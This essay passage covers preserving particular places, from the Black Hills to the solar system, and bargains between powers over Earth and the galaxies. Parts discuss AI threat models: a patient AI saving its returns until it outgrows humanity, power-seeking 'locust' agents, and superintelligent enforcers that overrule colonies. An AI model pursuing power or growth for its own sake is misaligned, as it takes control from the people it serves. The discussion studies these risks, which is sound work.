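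Sioux leaders named a price for the hills in 1875, so it is less clear that no payment could ever have met their wish. They asked for four times what the courts later decided the land had been worth, perhaps to end the talks or to save something from a loss they saw coming. The Sioux also disagree today about taking the money. Nineteen members of eight Sioux tribes went to court to have it paid out to individuals, and one of their lawyers argued that the government would never give the hills back.

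Refusing to sell has cost the Sioux money. If they had taken the $6 million in 1875 and earned 5% a year on it, they would now have about $9.5 billion, assuming they could have kept it from a government that had already broken one agreement with them. The refusal also keeps them from using the trust fund. The fund isn't what Christiano calls flexible influence, because the Sioux cannot spend it on whatever they later decide they want without appearing to give up their claim. Weaver calls them some of the poorest people in the country, so an extra $50 million a year (5% of the lower estimate) would matter a great deal to them.

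But this is weak evidence that such a value makes a people lose a race. The Sioux lost the hills to a much larger and better armed country, and loving the hills had not made them smaller or weaker. A Sioux nation that cared only about growth would probably have lost the gold too, perhaps after getting a better price. Congress used their need for food to pressure them, and they would have needed food whatever they valued.

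The case does show that taking a place and paying for it later can be profitable. The court awarded simple interest, so unpaid interest earned no further interest. If the United States had invested $17.1 million in 1877 at 5% and reinvested the returns, it would have had about $2.6 billion by 1980, and could have paid the award and kept 96% of that sum. A patient rival could plan on this, seizing whatever it wanted and paying once the amount had become trivial. The owner of something fungible would eventually be paid, but someone who wanted that particular place would get nothing they wanted.

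### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, thought that every sane person has some reluctance to make such exchanges. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. Sometimes the reason is personal, as when someone keeps a worn wedding ring. Cohen was more interested in how a valuable thing deserves care as the particular thing it is. He thought that people who care only about the amount of value in a thing treat it as a container for that value. He also thought that people should accept some things as given, because wanting mastery over everything is repugnant.

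Cohen thought the bias could be outweighed. Bader (2013) put the rule as a formula in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay. If an existing thing has value *x*, its replacement has value *y*, and the bias is worth Δ, people should make the exchange only if *y* − *x* is greater than Δ. Suppose an old chapel is worth 100 and the bias is worth 20. Its owners should not replace it with a building worth 110, but they should replace it with one worth 130.

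How much this protects the chapel depends on Δ, and Cohen declined to say how large it should be. Harry (2007) liked an early version of the essay but partly disagreed with Cohen on this point in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. Suppose the chapel and the best building that could replace it are both worth 100 today, and the value of the best possible replacement grows by 5% a year. It will be worth more than 120 in under four years. If the owners insisted on something ten times as good as the chapel, it would take about 47 years, and if they insisted on something a million times as good, about 283. In a growing economy, a bias of any fixed size therefore only delays the exchange. It has a low expansion tax for the same reason, since the holder gives up at most a fixed amount for each thing and eventually stops giving up even that. Under the Sioux position, no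 sum is enough, so growth never leads to an exchange.

Several philosophers have argued that Cohen's reasons don't support his conclusion. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, describes Samuel Scheffler's example of a painter who cares about particular paintings rather than the total amount of beauty in the world. She may still prefer making new paintings to preserving old ones, and might even destroy one of her own to make another that she knows will be worse. So someone can value particular things without being biased towards those that already exist.

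Bader objects that the replacement will have the same claim to protection once it exists. Before the exchange, the chapel counts for 120 and the new building for 110, so the owners should refuse. If somebody builds it anyway, the new building gains its own bias of 20 and counts for 130, more than the chapel they lost. The owners would have to dread the exchange beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. Cohen could reply that nobody may count a bias that their own choice would create, but that rule stops applying once the building is up.

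Bader also asked whether the bias should work in reverse for bad things. Suppose that a slum has a value of −10 and its existence makes it count for a further −5. Replacing it with a slum worth −12 would then look like an improvement. Once the new slum existed, it would count for −17, so replacing it with one worth −14 would look like another improvement, and so on. Bader concluded that adding extra value to existing things was probably the wrong way to protect them, and suggested that they might instead have a status that people must respect. This would demand more of a competitor, because extra value can be weighed against growth, while a duty of respect may forbid some profitable projects for as long as the thing exists.

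Cohen's view also gives the Sioux surprisingly little help. Jacob Nebel asked what Cohen should do if someone had just changed All Souls, his Oxford college, beyond recognition, and he could press a button to restore it. A conservative would surely want to press it, but Cohen's bias favours whatever exists now, which in the Black Hills includes towns, roads and Mount Rushmore. Cohen accepted that this was a shortcoming. To fix it, Quigley bases the bias on attachment. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, losing them hurts, and the attachment fades gradually after the loss. He defends a moderate bias of this kind, arguing that someone who always looks for improvements may be less happy than someone content with what they have. By his account, the Sioux still have a reason to want the hills back as long as each generation passes on its attachment, which has not faded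 much in almost 150 years.

### Mere habit?

A blunter objection is that all this is just status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one happens to have. Psychologists and economists have found this bias in cases where nobody could have a good reason for it. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some participants. The new owners typically wanted about twice as much to sell a mug as others would pay for one, though they had owned it for only a few minutes.

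Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would be bad too, they should explain why the present level happens to be the best. If they can't, they are probably biased. A similar check for objects would be to ask the chapel's owners whether they would exchange the new building for the chapel if they had started with the new building. If they would refuse the exchange in both directions, the quality of the buildings cannot explain their choices.

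Cohen could admit this, because he never claimed that the existing thing was the best one. The test identifies people who think they are judging quality when they are protecting what they have, whereas Cohen says openly that he is protecting it. The dispute is then about whether having something can be a reason to keep it. Most people think it can for a spouse but not for a mug, so a defender has to explain the difference. Quigley can point to the part each plays in a person's life. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) argues instead that certain properties of a thing directly justify conserving it, so its already being there plays no part in the justification. On that view, a place could deserve protection even if nobody was attached to it, which matters for planets that nobody has visited.

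### A forged forest

The Australian philosopher Robert Elliot gave a different reason for refusing a replacement. In *Faking Nature* (1982), he considered companies that wanted to mine sand on Fraser Island, off the coast of Queensland, and promised to restore the dunes and plants afterwards. He granted, for the sake of argument, that they could restore them perfectly. He still thought the island would be worth less, for the same reason that a perfect forgery is worth less than the original painting. He imagined being promised a Vermeer for his birthday and receiving an exact replica of one that had been destroyed. He would be disappointed, however good it looked, because he wanted a painting that Vermeer himself had made. He argued that people value a wild place partly because nobody designed it.

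Elliot objected to the claim that restoration fully makes up for the damage, which companies could use to justify almost any mine. He did not think that everything natural was good or that restoration was pointless, and a replanted hillside is much better than a bare one. But his comparison with forgery is imperfect, because a forger deceives people, while a company that puts up a sign saying "replanted in 1990" does not. Many landscapes that look wild were also partly shaped by people who burned, grazed or hunted there. If origin matters, it must be a matter of degree, and the owner of a heavily used wood has less to lose than Elliot's argument suggests.

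Sass (2021) notes in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that someone who judges acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting an object's history as valuable in itself. The original chapel is then worth more than a copy, even without a bias towards existing things. A replica made atom for atom separates these views, because it differs from the original only in its history.

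Suppose a machine scans a Vermeer, destroys it, and builds a copy with the same kinds of atom in the same places. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of an unknown physical state, so this is about as close as a copy could come. Someone who loves how the painting looks has lost nothing, but someone who wants a canvas that Vermeer touched has lost everything that made it special, even though no test of the object could reveal this. If the machine instead left the original intact and someone mixed up the two, the person who wants the original could identify it only from records of where each painting had been.

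Competition burdens the two people differently. The admirer of the painting's appearance could preserve it by measuring the colour and height of every hundredth of a millimetre. For a canvas half a metre square, that would take about 100 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the library in one of Shulman's space probes. The admirer can then let the painting burn and print another in a billion years. An atom-for-atom record would need several bits for each atom, so it would probably have more mass than the painting, and keeping the painting would be simpler. The lover of the original has to keep the painting in any case, along with trustworthy proof that nobody has swapped it. A rival could threaten to burn it, or merely spread a false rumour that it burned long ago.

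A forest makes the test harder. Scanning and destroying one would kill every animal in it, and copying a deer would not help the deer that died. A living forest also changes constantly. A replica of last Tuesday's forest would match it exactly, while the real forest has since lost leaves, grown wood and exchanged many of its atoms with the air. Yet a person who loves the forest behind their house regards the changed forest as the same one and the exact copy as a substitute. What they value must be its unbroken history in one place, which no description of the forest can store. The Sioux likewise still want the Black Hills after a century and a half of mining, and after sculptors carved the faces of four presidents into one of them.

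People who love such places can tolerate a lot of damage and still have the thing they love, which makes the places more robust than paintings in one way. But nobody can restart a broken history, so an owner who cares about a place's history has to protect it throughout the race. Resources that arrive afterwards cannot help. Leaving the whole Earth intact handicaps a power most while it is still confined to the planet. Protecting one range of hills is a much smaller handicap, because the hills are a small part of the land.

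### Seven-eighths of the solar system

Some people want to protect far larger places than the Black Hills. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan propose that humanity use at most one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable material and leave the rest as wilderness. They count planets, moons, asteroids and comets but not the Sun. The limit would apply to the total, so heavy mining in one region would require more restraint elsewhere.

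They worry mainly about running out of resources, and say that protecting nature from people is not their primary concern. If use grows by a steady percentage, the last stages go very quickly. At 3.5% a year, use doubles every 20.1 years, so the three doublings from one-eighth to the whole take about 60 years, as they say. Their introduction says that an economy growing at 3.5% becomes nearly 20 times larger in a century, but that is the figure for 3%. At 3.5% it becomes 31 times larger, as their table shows. They chose three doublings as a stopping distance because people would need time to rebuild an economy that depended on new material. They thought an earlier limit would make predictions too sensitive to small errors in the growth rate.

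They also estimated, using iron as an example, that people would use the first eighth in about 400 years. The asteroid belt holds about a billion billion tonnes of iron, but some 60% of it is in the four largest asteroids, which they would set aside. An eighth of the rest is about 50 million billion tonnes, or 600,000 times the 82 billion tonnes of known reserves on Earth. Their figure of more than a million times is right only if miners may also use the four largest asteroids. The table is based on space mining starting at Earth's present iron ore output of 2.2 billion tonnes a year.

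| Growth in use a year | Doubling time | Years to use the first eighth | Years from an eighth to the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 660 | 105 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 395 | 60 |
| 10% | 7 years | 155 | 22 |
| 100% | 1 year | 24 | 3 |

The 400-year estimate therefore holds up, but the count starts only when mining in space is as large as iron mining on Earth is now, and it depends heavily on the growth rate. The last row uses the initial growth rate that Davidson and Hadshar expect for robot factories, which leaves three years to rebuild an economy. Finding more material helps very little. The Kuiper Belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much as the asteroid belt, which would add 67 years at 3.5% growth. Recycling would help more, because it slows the growth in the use of new material.

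### One's own land and everybody's

A power that owns half the solar system could follow the rule on its own property. It would then have an eighth as much usable material as a rival that used all of the other half. This loss is large, but it happens once, and the ratio then stays the same. Most owners want to preserve far less. Someone who wants one asteroid in a thousand left untouched can buy or claim those asteroids and give up a thousandth of the material. Owners can satisfy such wishes about their own property by giving up a limited share of their material, as long as they can defend the property.

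Elvis and Milligan's proposal concerns what everyone does, and no power can secure that from its own budget. Suppose that ten equal powers have together used one-eighth of the material, and that nine of them then stop taking more. The tenth has used an eightieth, and its use keeps growing at 3.5% a year. It will take all the rest in about 124 years, compared with 60 if none of them had stopped. If a hundred powers shared the eighth and only one refused to stop, it would take about 190 years, so the restraint of the other 99 would add a little over a century. In either case, the power that refused would end up with nearly nine-tenths of the material.

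Some wishes about what other people do fail even sooner. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (Likavčan, 2025) describes a group of thinkers who regard other worlds as valuable in themselves. The astronomer Woodruff Sullivan proposed that people should cause no physical or biological harm to any planetary body. NASA already requires hardware that lands on Mars to carry fewer than 500,000 bacterial spores. If someone cares that Mars has never had life from Earth on it, one careless lander, sent by anyone, could permanently defeat that wish. Owning most of the planet would not help, since Martian winds would eventually spread local contamination.

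Likavčan thinks the picture of an untouched wilderness will soon be hard to defend. Samples from asteroids suggest that the ingredients of life came to Earth from space, so he prefers to see the solar system as a construction site that has always been busy, with conservation as one way of building. He wants practical rules instead of absolute ones. These are easier to live with in a race, because a power can make up for a breach in one place by holding back in another, as Elvis and Milligan also propose. They would not satisfy Sullivan, who considers every world unique.

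People who want to protect the same place may want different things done there. The US Wilderness Act of 1964 describes wilderness as land where "man himself is a visitor who does not remain". The treaty of 1868 promised the Sioux that they could live in the Black Hills undisturbed. Elvis and Milligan say that wilderness need not mean land cleared of its indigenous people, but a strict reading of the Act would still make the Sioux visitors there. Whoever controls such a place has to choose between these wishes, and the losing side cannot buy a substitute elsewhere.

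Wishes about what others do also expose their holder to threats that are harder to guard against. A rival can threaten an owner's painting only by reaching it, and guards can stop that. If the owner cares what happens to every planet, the rival can threaten to strip-mine a planet of its own, and guards can't prevent that unless they can invade. The more widely someone cares, the more a rival already has that it can threaten to damage. A patient holder of such a wish might plan to become strong enough to forbid the mining later, but the miners may have finished by then. Unless the holder can overpower everyone, it needs their agreement, and Elvis and Milligan argue that people will agree to limits far more easily now, before anyone has money invested in breaking them.

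## Agreements that leave Earth alone and divide up space

Agreement should be easier when the parties want different parts of the universe. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes one such bargain. Suppose most people would be content to fill the Milky Way with a pleasant version of human society, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible, anywhere. The first group could keep the Milky Way and let the second have every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they want. People who mainly want to protect Earth could ask for even less space.

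### Trading galaxies for a planet

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as any trade that is possible only because the parties' moral views differ. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor and eats meat. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

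The same can happen with planets and galaxies. Suppose two groups, the stewards and the settlers, are equally strong. The stewards want Earth to stay intact. Out of 100 points, they give 99 to that and 1 to owning all the galaxies. The settlers want as many happy lives as possible and don't mind where, so they count one point for each 1% of the galaxies they own. Giving up Earth has no visible effect on their score, because even the whole Milky Way is only one of some 20 billion galaxies within reach. If the two groups cannot agree, they fight. Earth then has a 50% chance of surviving, and each side gets half the galaxies.

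| Outcome | Stewards' score | Settlers' score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50 | 50 |
| Earth is safe, and each side takes half the galaxies | 99.5 | 50 |
| Earth is safe, and the settlers take nine-tenths | 99.1 | 90 |
| Earth is safe, and the settlers take them all | 99 | 100 |

Neither side would accept less than it gets without a deal. The settlers gain nothing from an even split, so they will want more than half the galaxies. The stewards could give up every galaxy and still nearly double their score. The split they reach depends on how they bargain. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that picks the outcome where the product of the two sides' gains is largest. If the settlers' share of the galaxies is *s*, the stewards gain 50 − *s* and the settlers gain 100*s* − 50. The product is largest when *s* is 1, so under this rule the settlers get all the galaxies.

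The stewards could be much weaker and still make this trade. If a fight gave them only a 1% chance of saving Earth and 1% of the galaxies, they would score 1 without a deal, and the settlers would score 99. The trade in the last row would still improve both scores. Forethought compares such a minority to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He could end up with most of them, though he owns very little of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money. If the world divided the 20 billion galaxies equally among everyone alive, each person would get about 2.4, so a single steward could offer a settler two galaxies to leave Earth alone.

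But the settlers will make concessions only for something they would not otherwise get. Ord calls this a problem of *counterfactual trust*. Paul has to believe that Victoria would not have given the money anyway. If the settlers think the stewards would never have left Earth, they will concede nothing for the stewards' claim to the galaxies. The stewards would have to look as though they might go, perhaps by building probes of their own.

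### Values that suit this trade

An agreement like this suits most of the present-bound values in the earlier cases. Someone who wants people now alive to live well, or Welsh to stay in use, needs particular things soon, while a patient utilitarian needs large amounts of resources and can wait. Forethought expects even very advanced societies to trade on differences like these, because some groups will care more about nearby places than distant ones, or want resources sooner than others do. The settlers could therefore also give the stewards food, medicine and guards during the first few years, in return for galaxies that nobody can reach for millions of years.

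A utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer have much less to offer each other. Both would get twice as much value from twice as many galaxies, so if each owns half, no trade of galaxies would make both better off. They can still gain by not fighting. They might also find a use of the same resources that satisfies both, just as people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise. Forethought thinks this is unlikely when each side wants something very specific. Its example is Annie and Bob, who both value worship but worship different gods. Either of them could trade more easily with Claudia, who cares about the environment. Two peoples who regard the same hill as holy would have the same difficulty trading with each other as Annie and Bob.

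Wishes about what happens everywhere are also hard to satisfy through trade. Sparing Earth would not be enough for Sullivan, who wants nobody to harm any planet. A group that hates suffering might do better, since it could pay the settlers to avoid causing it. Forethought expects that people who care about digital minds could buy better treatment for them if providing it took few resources. But Ord notes that a trade cannot require somebody to do what they believe is forbidden, so a steward who thinks it wrong to hand over a galaxy to people who will fill it with miserable workers could not accept any offer for it.

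Forethought points out that people who bargain while they are poor may get most of what they want from a few goods. Once they are very rich and have those goods, they may want as many resources as possible. Stewards who sign an agreement early would probably be satisfied with Earth, but they or their descendants may later wish they had kept some galaxies.

### A promise from the stronger side

The stewards give up their claims at the start, but the settlers have to leave Earth alone for as long as it exists. Suppose both sides begin with 1,200 terawatts of industry, the level that keeps Earth's warming to 0.7°C. The stewards stay at that level while the settlers double their industry in space every year. After ten years the settlers are about a thousand times as strong, and after twenty about a million times. Nobody on Earth could then force them to keep their promise, just as the Sioux could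 not force the United States to keep the treaty of 1868. Economists and political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Both sides would gain from the deal, but the stewards have reason to refuse it because the settlers will later be free to break it.

The settlers' temptation to seize Earth would shrink over time. For about the first seven years, the sunlight falling on Earth would exceed all the energy they had in space, so seizing the planet could more than double their supply. After 38 years they would be collecting nearly all the Sun's light, and Earth would add less than a billionth. The danger is therefore greatest in the first decade, when the settlers are already much stronger and Earth would still add substantially to their energy. The stewards could protect themselves by expanding alongside the settlers for the first few decades and handing over their share afterwards.

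Even a small gain may tempt a settler who cares only about the number of happy lives to break the deal. Ord remarks that if nobody can enforce a deal, and breaking it would not hurt anyone's reputation, most theories that judge acts by their results imply that keeping it is wrong. People who refuse on principle to lie or break promises make better partners. Such scruples can slow an agent down in a race, but here they would gain the settlers galaxies, because the settlers' score rises from 50 points to 100 only if the stewards trust them.

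Ord suggests several ways to make moral trades safer, but they work badly when one side grows much faster than the other. Victoria can ask Paul every year whether he is still a vegetarian and stop donating if he isn't. The stewards would have to release their claims a little at a time, because once they had given up all the galaxies, they would have nothing left to withhold. Ord also suggests that each side put money in escrow, held by a third party, and lose it if they break the deal. The settlers could deposit Jupiter, which has 318 times the mass of Earth. But whoever guarded Jupiter would need to stay strong enough to keep the settlers from taking it back, and a guard that strong could protect Earth directly.

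### When the weaker side can make threats

So far, the danger to the stewards has come from a stronger party, but a weaker party can also take more than its share if it would lose less from a disaster. Christiano listed this as one way his strategy-stealing assumption might fail.

Suppose a majority holds 90% of the galaxies and a minority holds 10%. The majority gives 50 points to an intact Earth and 50 to owning all the galaxies. If everyone keeps what they have, the majority scores 95. The minority cares only about galaxies and scores 10. It threatens to destroy Earth in a war that would also destroy a fifth of its own galaxies. War would leave the majority with 45 and the minority with 8. If the majority instead surrendered every galaxy to save Earth, it would score 50. The majority would therefore rather give up any number of galaxies, even all of them, than fight, and the minority has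 this power only because the majority cares about Earth.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor describes each side as choosing a fallback plan in case the talks fail. The two plans together determine what each side would get without an agreement, and the bargain starts from there. Each side therefore has a reason to prepare a fallback that hurts the other as much as possible. Diffractor suggests ways to make bargains depend less on threats, but treats the problem as unsolved.

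Forethought worries that threats could destroy much of the future's value. If people weigh great harms more heavily than equally great benefits, then spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats might cancel out most of what everyone else achieves. People with good values may also be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat. The obvious remedy is a legal system that punishes threats, but Forethought doubts that everyone would accept one or that it would last. A minority like the one above would have a clear reason to refuse.

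Tobias Baumann, who wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggested in 2018 that agents could deflect threats with *surrogate goals*. The stewards might build an AI that cares slightly more about one lifeless asteroid than about Earth, and would give up just as much to save it. A blackmailer would then do better to threaten the asteroid, and if the talks failed, the asteroid would be lost instead of Earth. The stewards would still have to give in to extortion to save the asteroid, and the method works only if the blackmailer believes that the AI really cares about it.

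### Why paying locusts doesn't work

A settler leaves Earth alone because the galaxies are worth more to it. Carlsmith's locusts, by contrast, want growth and consumption for their own sake, so they would use whatever the stewards gave them to grow further. A far-sighted locust might spare Earth for a while if what it received helped it expand faster than Earth's resources would. It would then return as a stronger enemy once it had used up everything else nearby. The stewards would also have harmed everyone in its path, who had no part in the deal.

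Locusts would not sign an agreement to slow down either, because they don't want to. To restrain them, the other parties need to be able to stop them or keep anyone from creating them.

### Taxing savers and stopping minorities

Christiano noted that a majority that prefers to spend its wealth can tax savers to keep a patient minority from outgrowing it. In the earlier example, humans save a tenth of their returns while an AI saves everything. To hold the AI's share steady, the humans would have to take nine-tenths of its income each year, which is 4.5% of its wealth at 5% growth and 45% at 50% growth.

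The AI doesn't have to agree to this tax, but the majority has to agree before the AI catches up. At 50% growth, the majority has about ten years. One state might offer the AI a lower rate in return for its business, and if enough states did this, the tax would fail. The tax would also fall on anyone saving for a good cause. And it would spoil the deal between stewards and settlers, because the settlers agreed to spare Earth in order to expand.

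The majority could instead join forces to stop a minority's expansion, which Christiano mentioned as an alternative to racing. The allies would have little time to act. If they had 99 times the rival's industry and stopped growing, a rival that doubled its industry every year would catch up in less than seven years, and one that doubled every month would catch up in less than seven months. The allies would have to attack a rival that might not have done anything wrong yet, and each would prefer to let the others do the fighting. A coalition strong enough to stop a locust could also just as easily stop a harmless sect, and Forethought warns that a majority may ban something valuable simply because only a minority values it.

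### Banning dangerous agents

Carlsmith's ban on creating locusts would take effect earlier than a tax or an army. Before the first probes left, everyone able to build locusts would have to accept the ban or have it imposed on them. If one group evaded it and launched, others might never catch its probes. Carlsmith also considered limits on space settlement, reproduction, new technology and military power.

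Enforcers would also have trouble deciding which agents to ban. Carlsmith described steady pressure toward locust values, because agents that come to want power for its own sake tend to do better than those that only use it. An agent that was safe at launch might therefore become dangerous later. There is also no single scale for how competitive an agent is, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A member of his audience suggested tolerating every value system except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values was dangerous, but thought people would still have to check the others one by one.

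He worried at least as much about a ban that succeeded. It might lead to totalitarian rule, or only to stagnation like that of an old guild that keeps newcomers out. He compared the enforcers to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children after hearing that they would overthrow him. He observed that people who ask for strong central control usually imagine their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one. He still favoured restraint, but could not tell in advance whether a particular ban would do more good than harm.

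### AI systems that enforce the deal

Forethought hopes that superintelligent AI will make unbreakable contracts possible. The settlers might build AIs as committed to keeping the promise to spare Earth as they are to happy lives, and let the stewards inspect the design. Both sides would have to agree on the AIs' design before the stewards gave anything up. The settlers would have to hand all later decisions to these AIs, because any AI built without the promise could break it. If the inspectors missed a flaw, the stewards would find out only when they were too weak to respond.

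Another option is an independent enforcer. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting a superintelligent AI on every probe that leaves the solar system, because distance makes contracts hard to enforce. If someone in the Andromeda galaxy cheats on a contract with someone on Earth, the news takes more than two million years to arrive, and the cheat profits all that time. The AIs would act much like what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. Each AI would be powerful enough to overrule everyone else in its colony. It would let no probe leave without a copy of itself, and it would block wasteful racing, attempts to destroy the universe and the creation of astronomical suffering. People in different star systems could also ask it to enforce their contracts.

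Forethought admits that its plan has serious drawbacks. The AIs would enforce whatever rules people had chosen at the start, so a bad rule might last forever. A fault in a single shared design would affect every colony, but using many designs would make it more likely that at least one failed. The AIs would probably have to monitor every large factory. Forethought would oppose the plan unless someone could guarantee that the AIs would enforce only a narrow set of rules. It suggests that the AIs could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other.

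Somebody would also have to write the rules and define their terms. The supplement on governing space to *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, briefly proposed the nightwatchman before Forethought developed it. A commenter on the scenario welcomed the supplement's admission that torture and slavery are hard to define. "Leave Earth alone" would need a careful definition too, since a power could shade the planet or warm it with waste heat without landing on it.

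The plan would do little to protect Earth in the first decade, when the settlers' factories are still in the solar system and their temptation to seize Earth is strongest. Its guards travel on probes to other stars. The stewards would need a guard at home, stronger than both sides, before either side started to build.

### Who owns what there is to divide

Nobody currently owns the galaxies or the asteroids. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space. According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, people used to read this as a ban on all appropriation, including private property, because private owners rely on states to protect their rights. Companies and their political allies now argue for narrower readings, and lawyers dispute whether someone who digs up material in space may keep it.

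Trade would require some form of ownership. *AI 2040 Plan A* imagines giving people property rights in distant galaxies, which they could exchange for assets on Earth. Buteau stresses in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the scenario is mainly a recommendation, so its treatment of property matters more than it would in a prediction. In the scenario's epilogue, some people buy up other people's galaxies, and today's differences in wealth become permanent. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a 2026 reply, objects strongly to this part of an otherwise welcome future and points out that the claims need not be tradable. But without trade, a steward could not swap a galaxy for Earth's safety. One compromise would be to let people exchange galaxies for promises to protect a place, but not for money.

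Others think the whole discussion is naive. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes the belief that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies to "a huge lack of imagination". If property rights do not survive superintelligence, the stewards will have nothing to sell, and whether anyone spares Earth will depend on who holds power and what they care about.

Agreements about the solar system are more urgent than agreements about galaxies. *How to Make the Future Better* gives two reasons why rules for space could matter, one of which is the chance to grab the solar system's unowned resources. It also recommends preventing any single country from dominating the others after AI overtakes human workers, perhaps by having several countries develop such AI in a shared project. A dominant country could break a deal about Earth whenever it liked. The paper adds that some of these measures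 could fuel an arms race.

Companies are already moving industry into space. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* reports that SpaceX, which has merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has proposed launching up to a million data-centre satellites. Google plans about 80 by 2027, and the startup Starcloud trained an AI model in orbit in December 2025. The article is mainly about how this leaves out the poorer countries of the Global South. Those countries are home to most of the world's people and would lose as much as anyone if a deal about Earth failed, but they have few rockets or data centres to bargain with.
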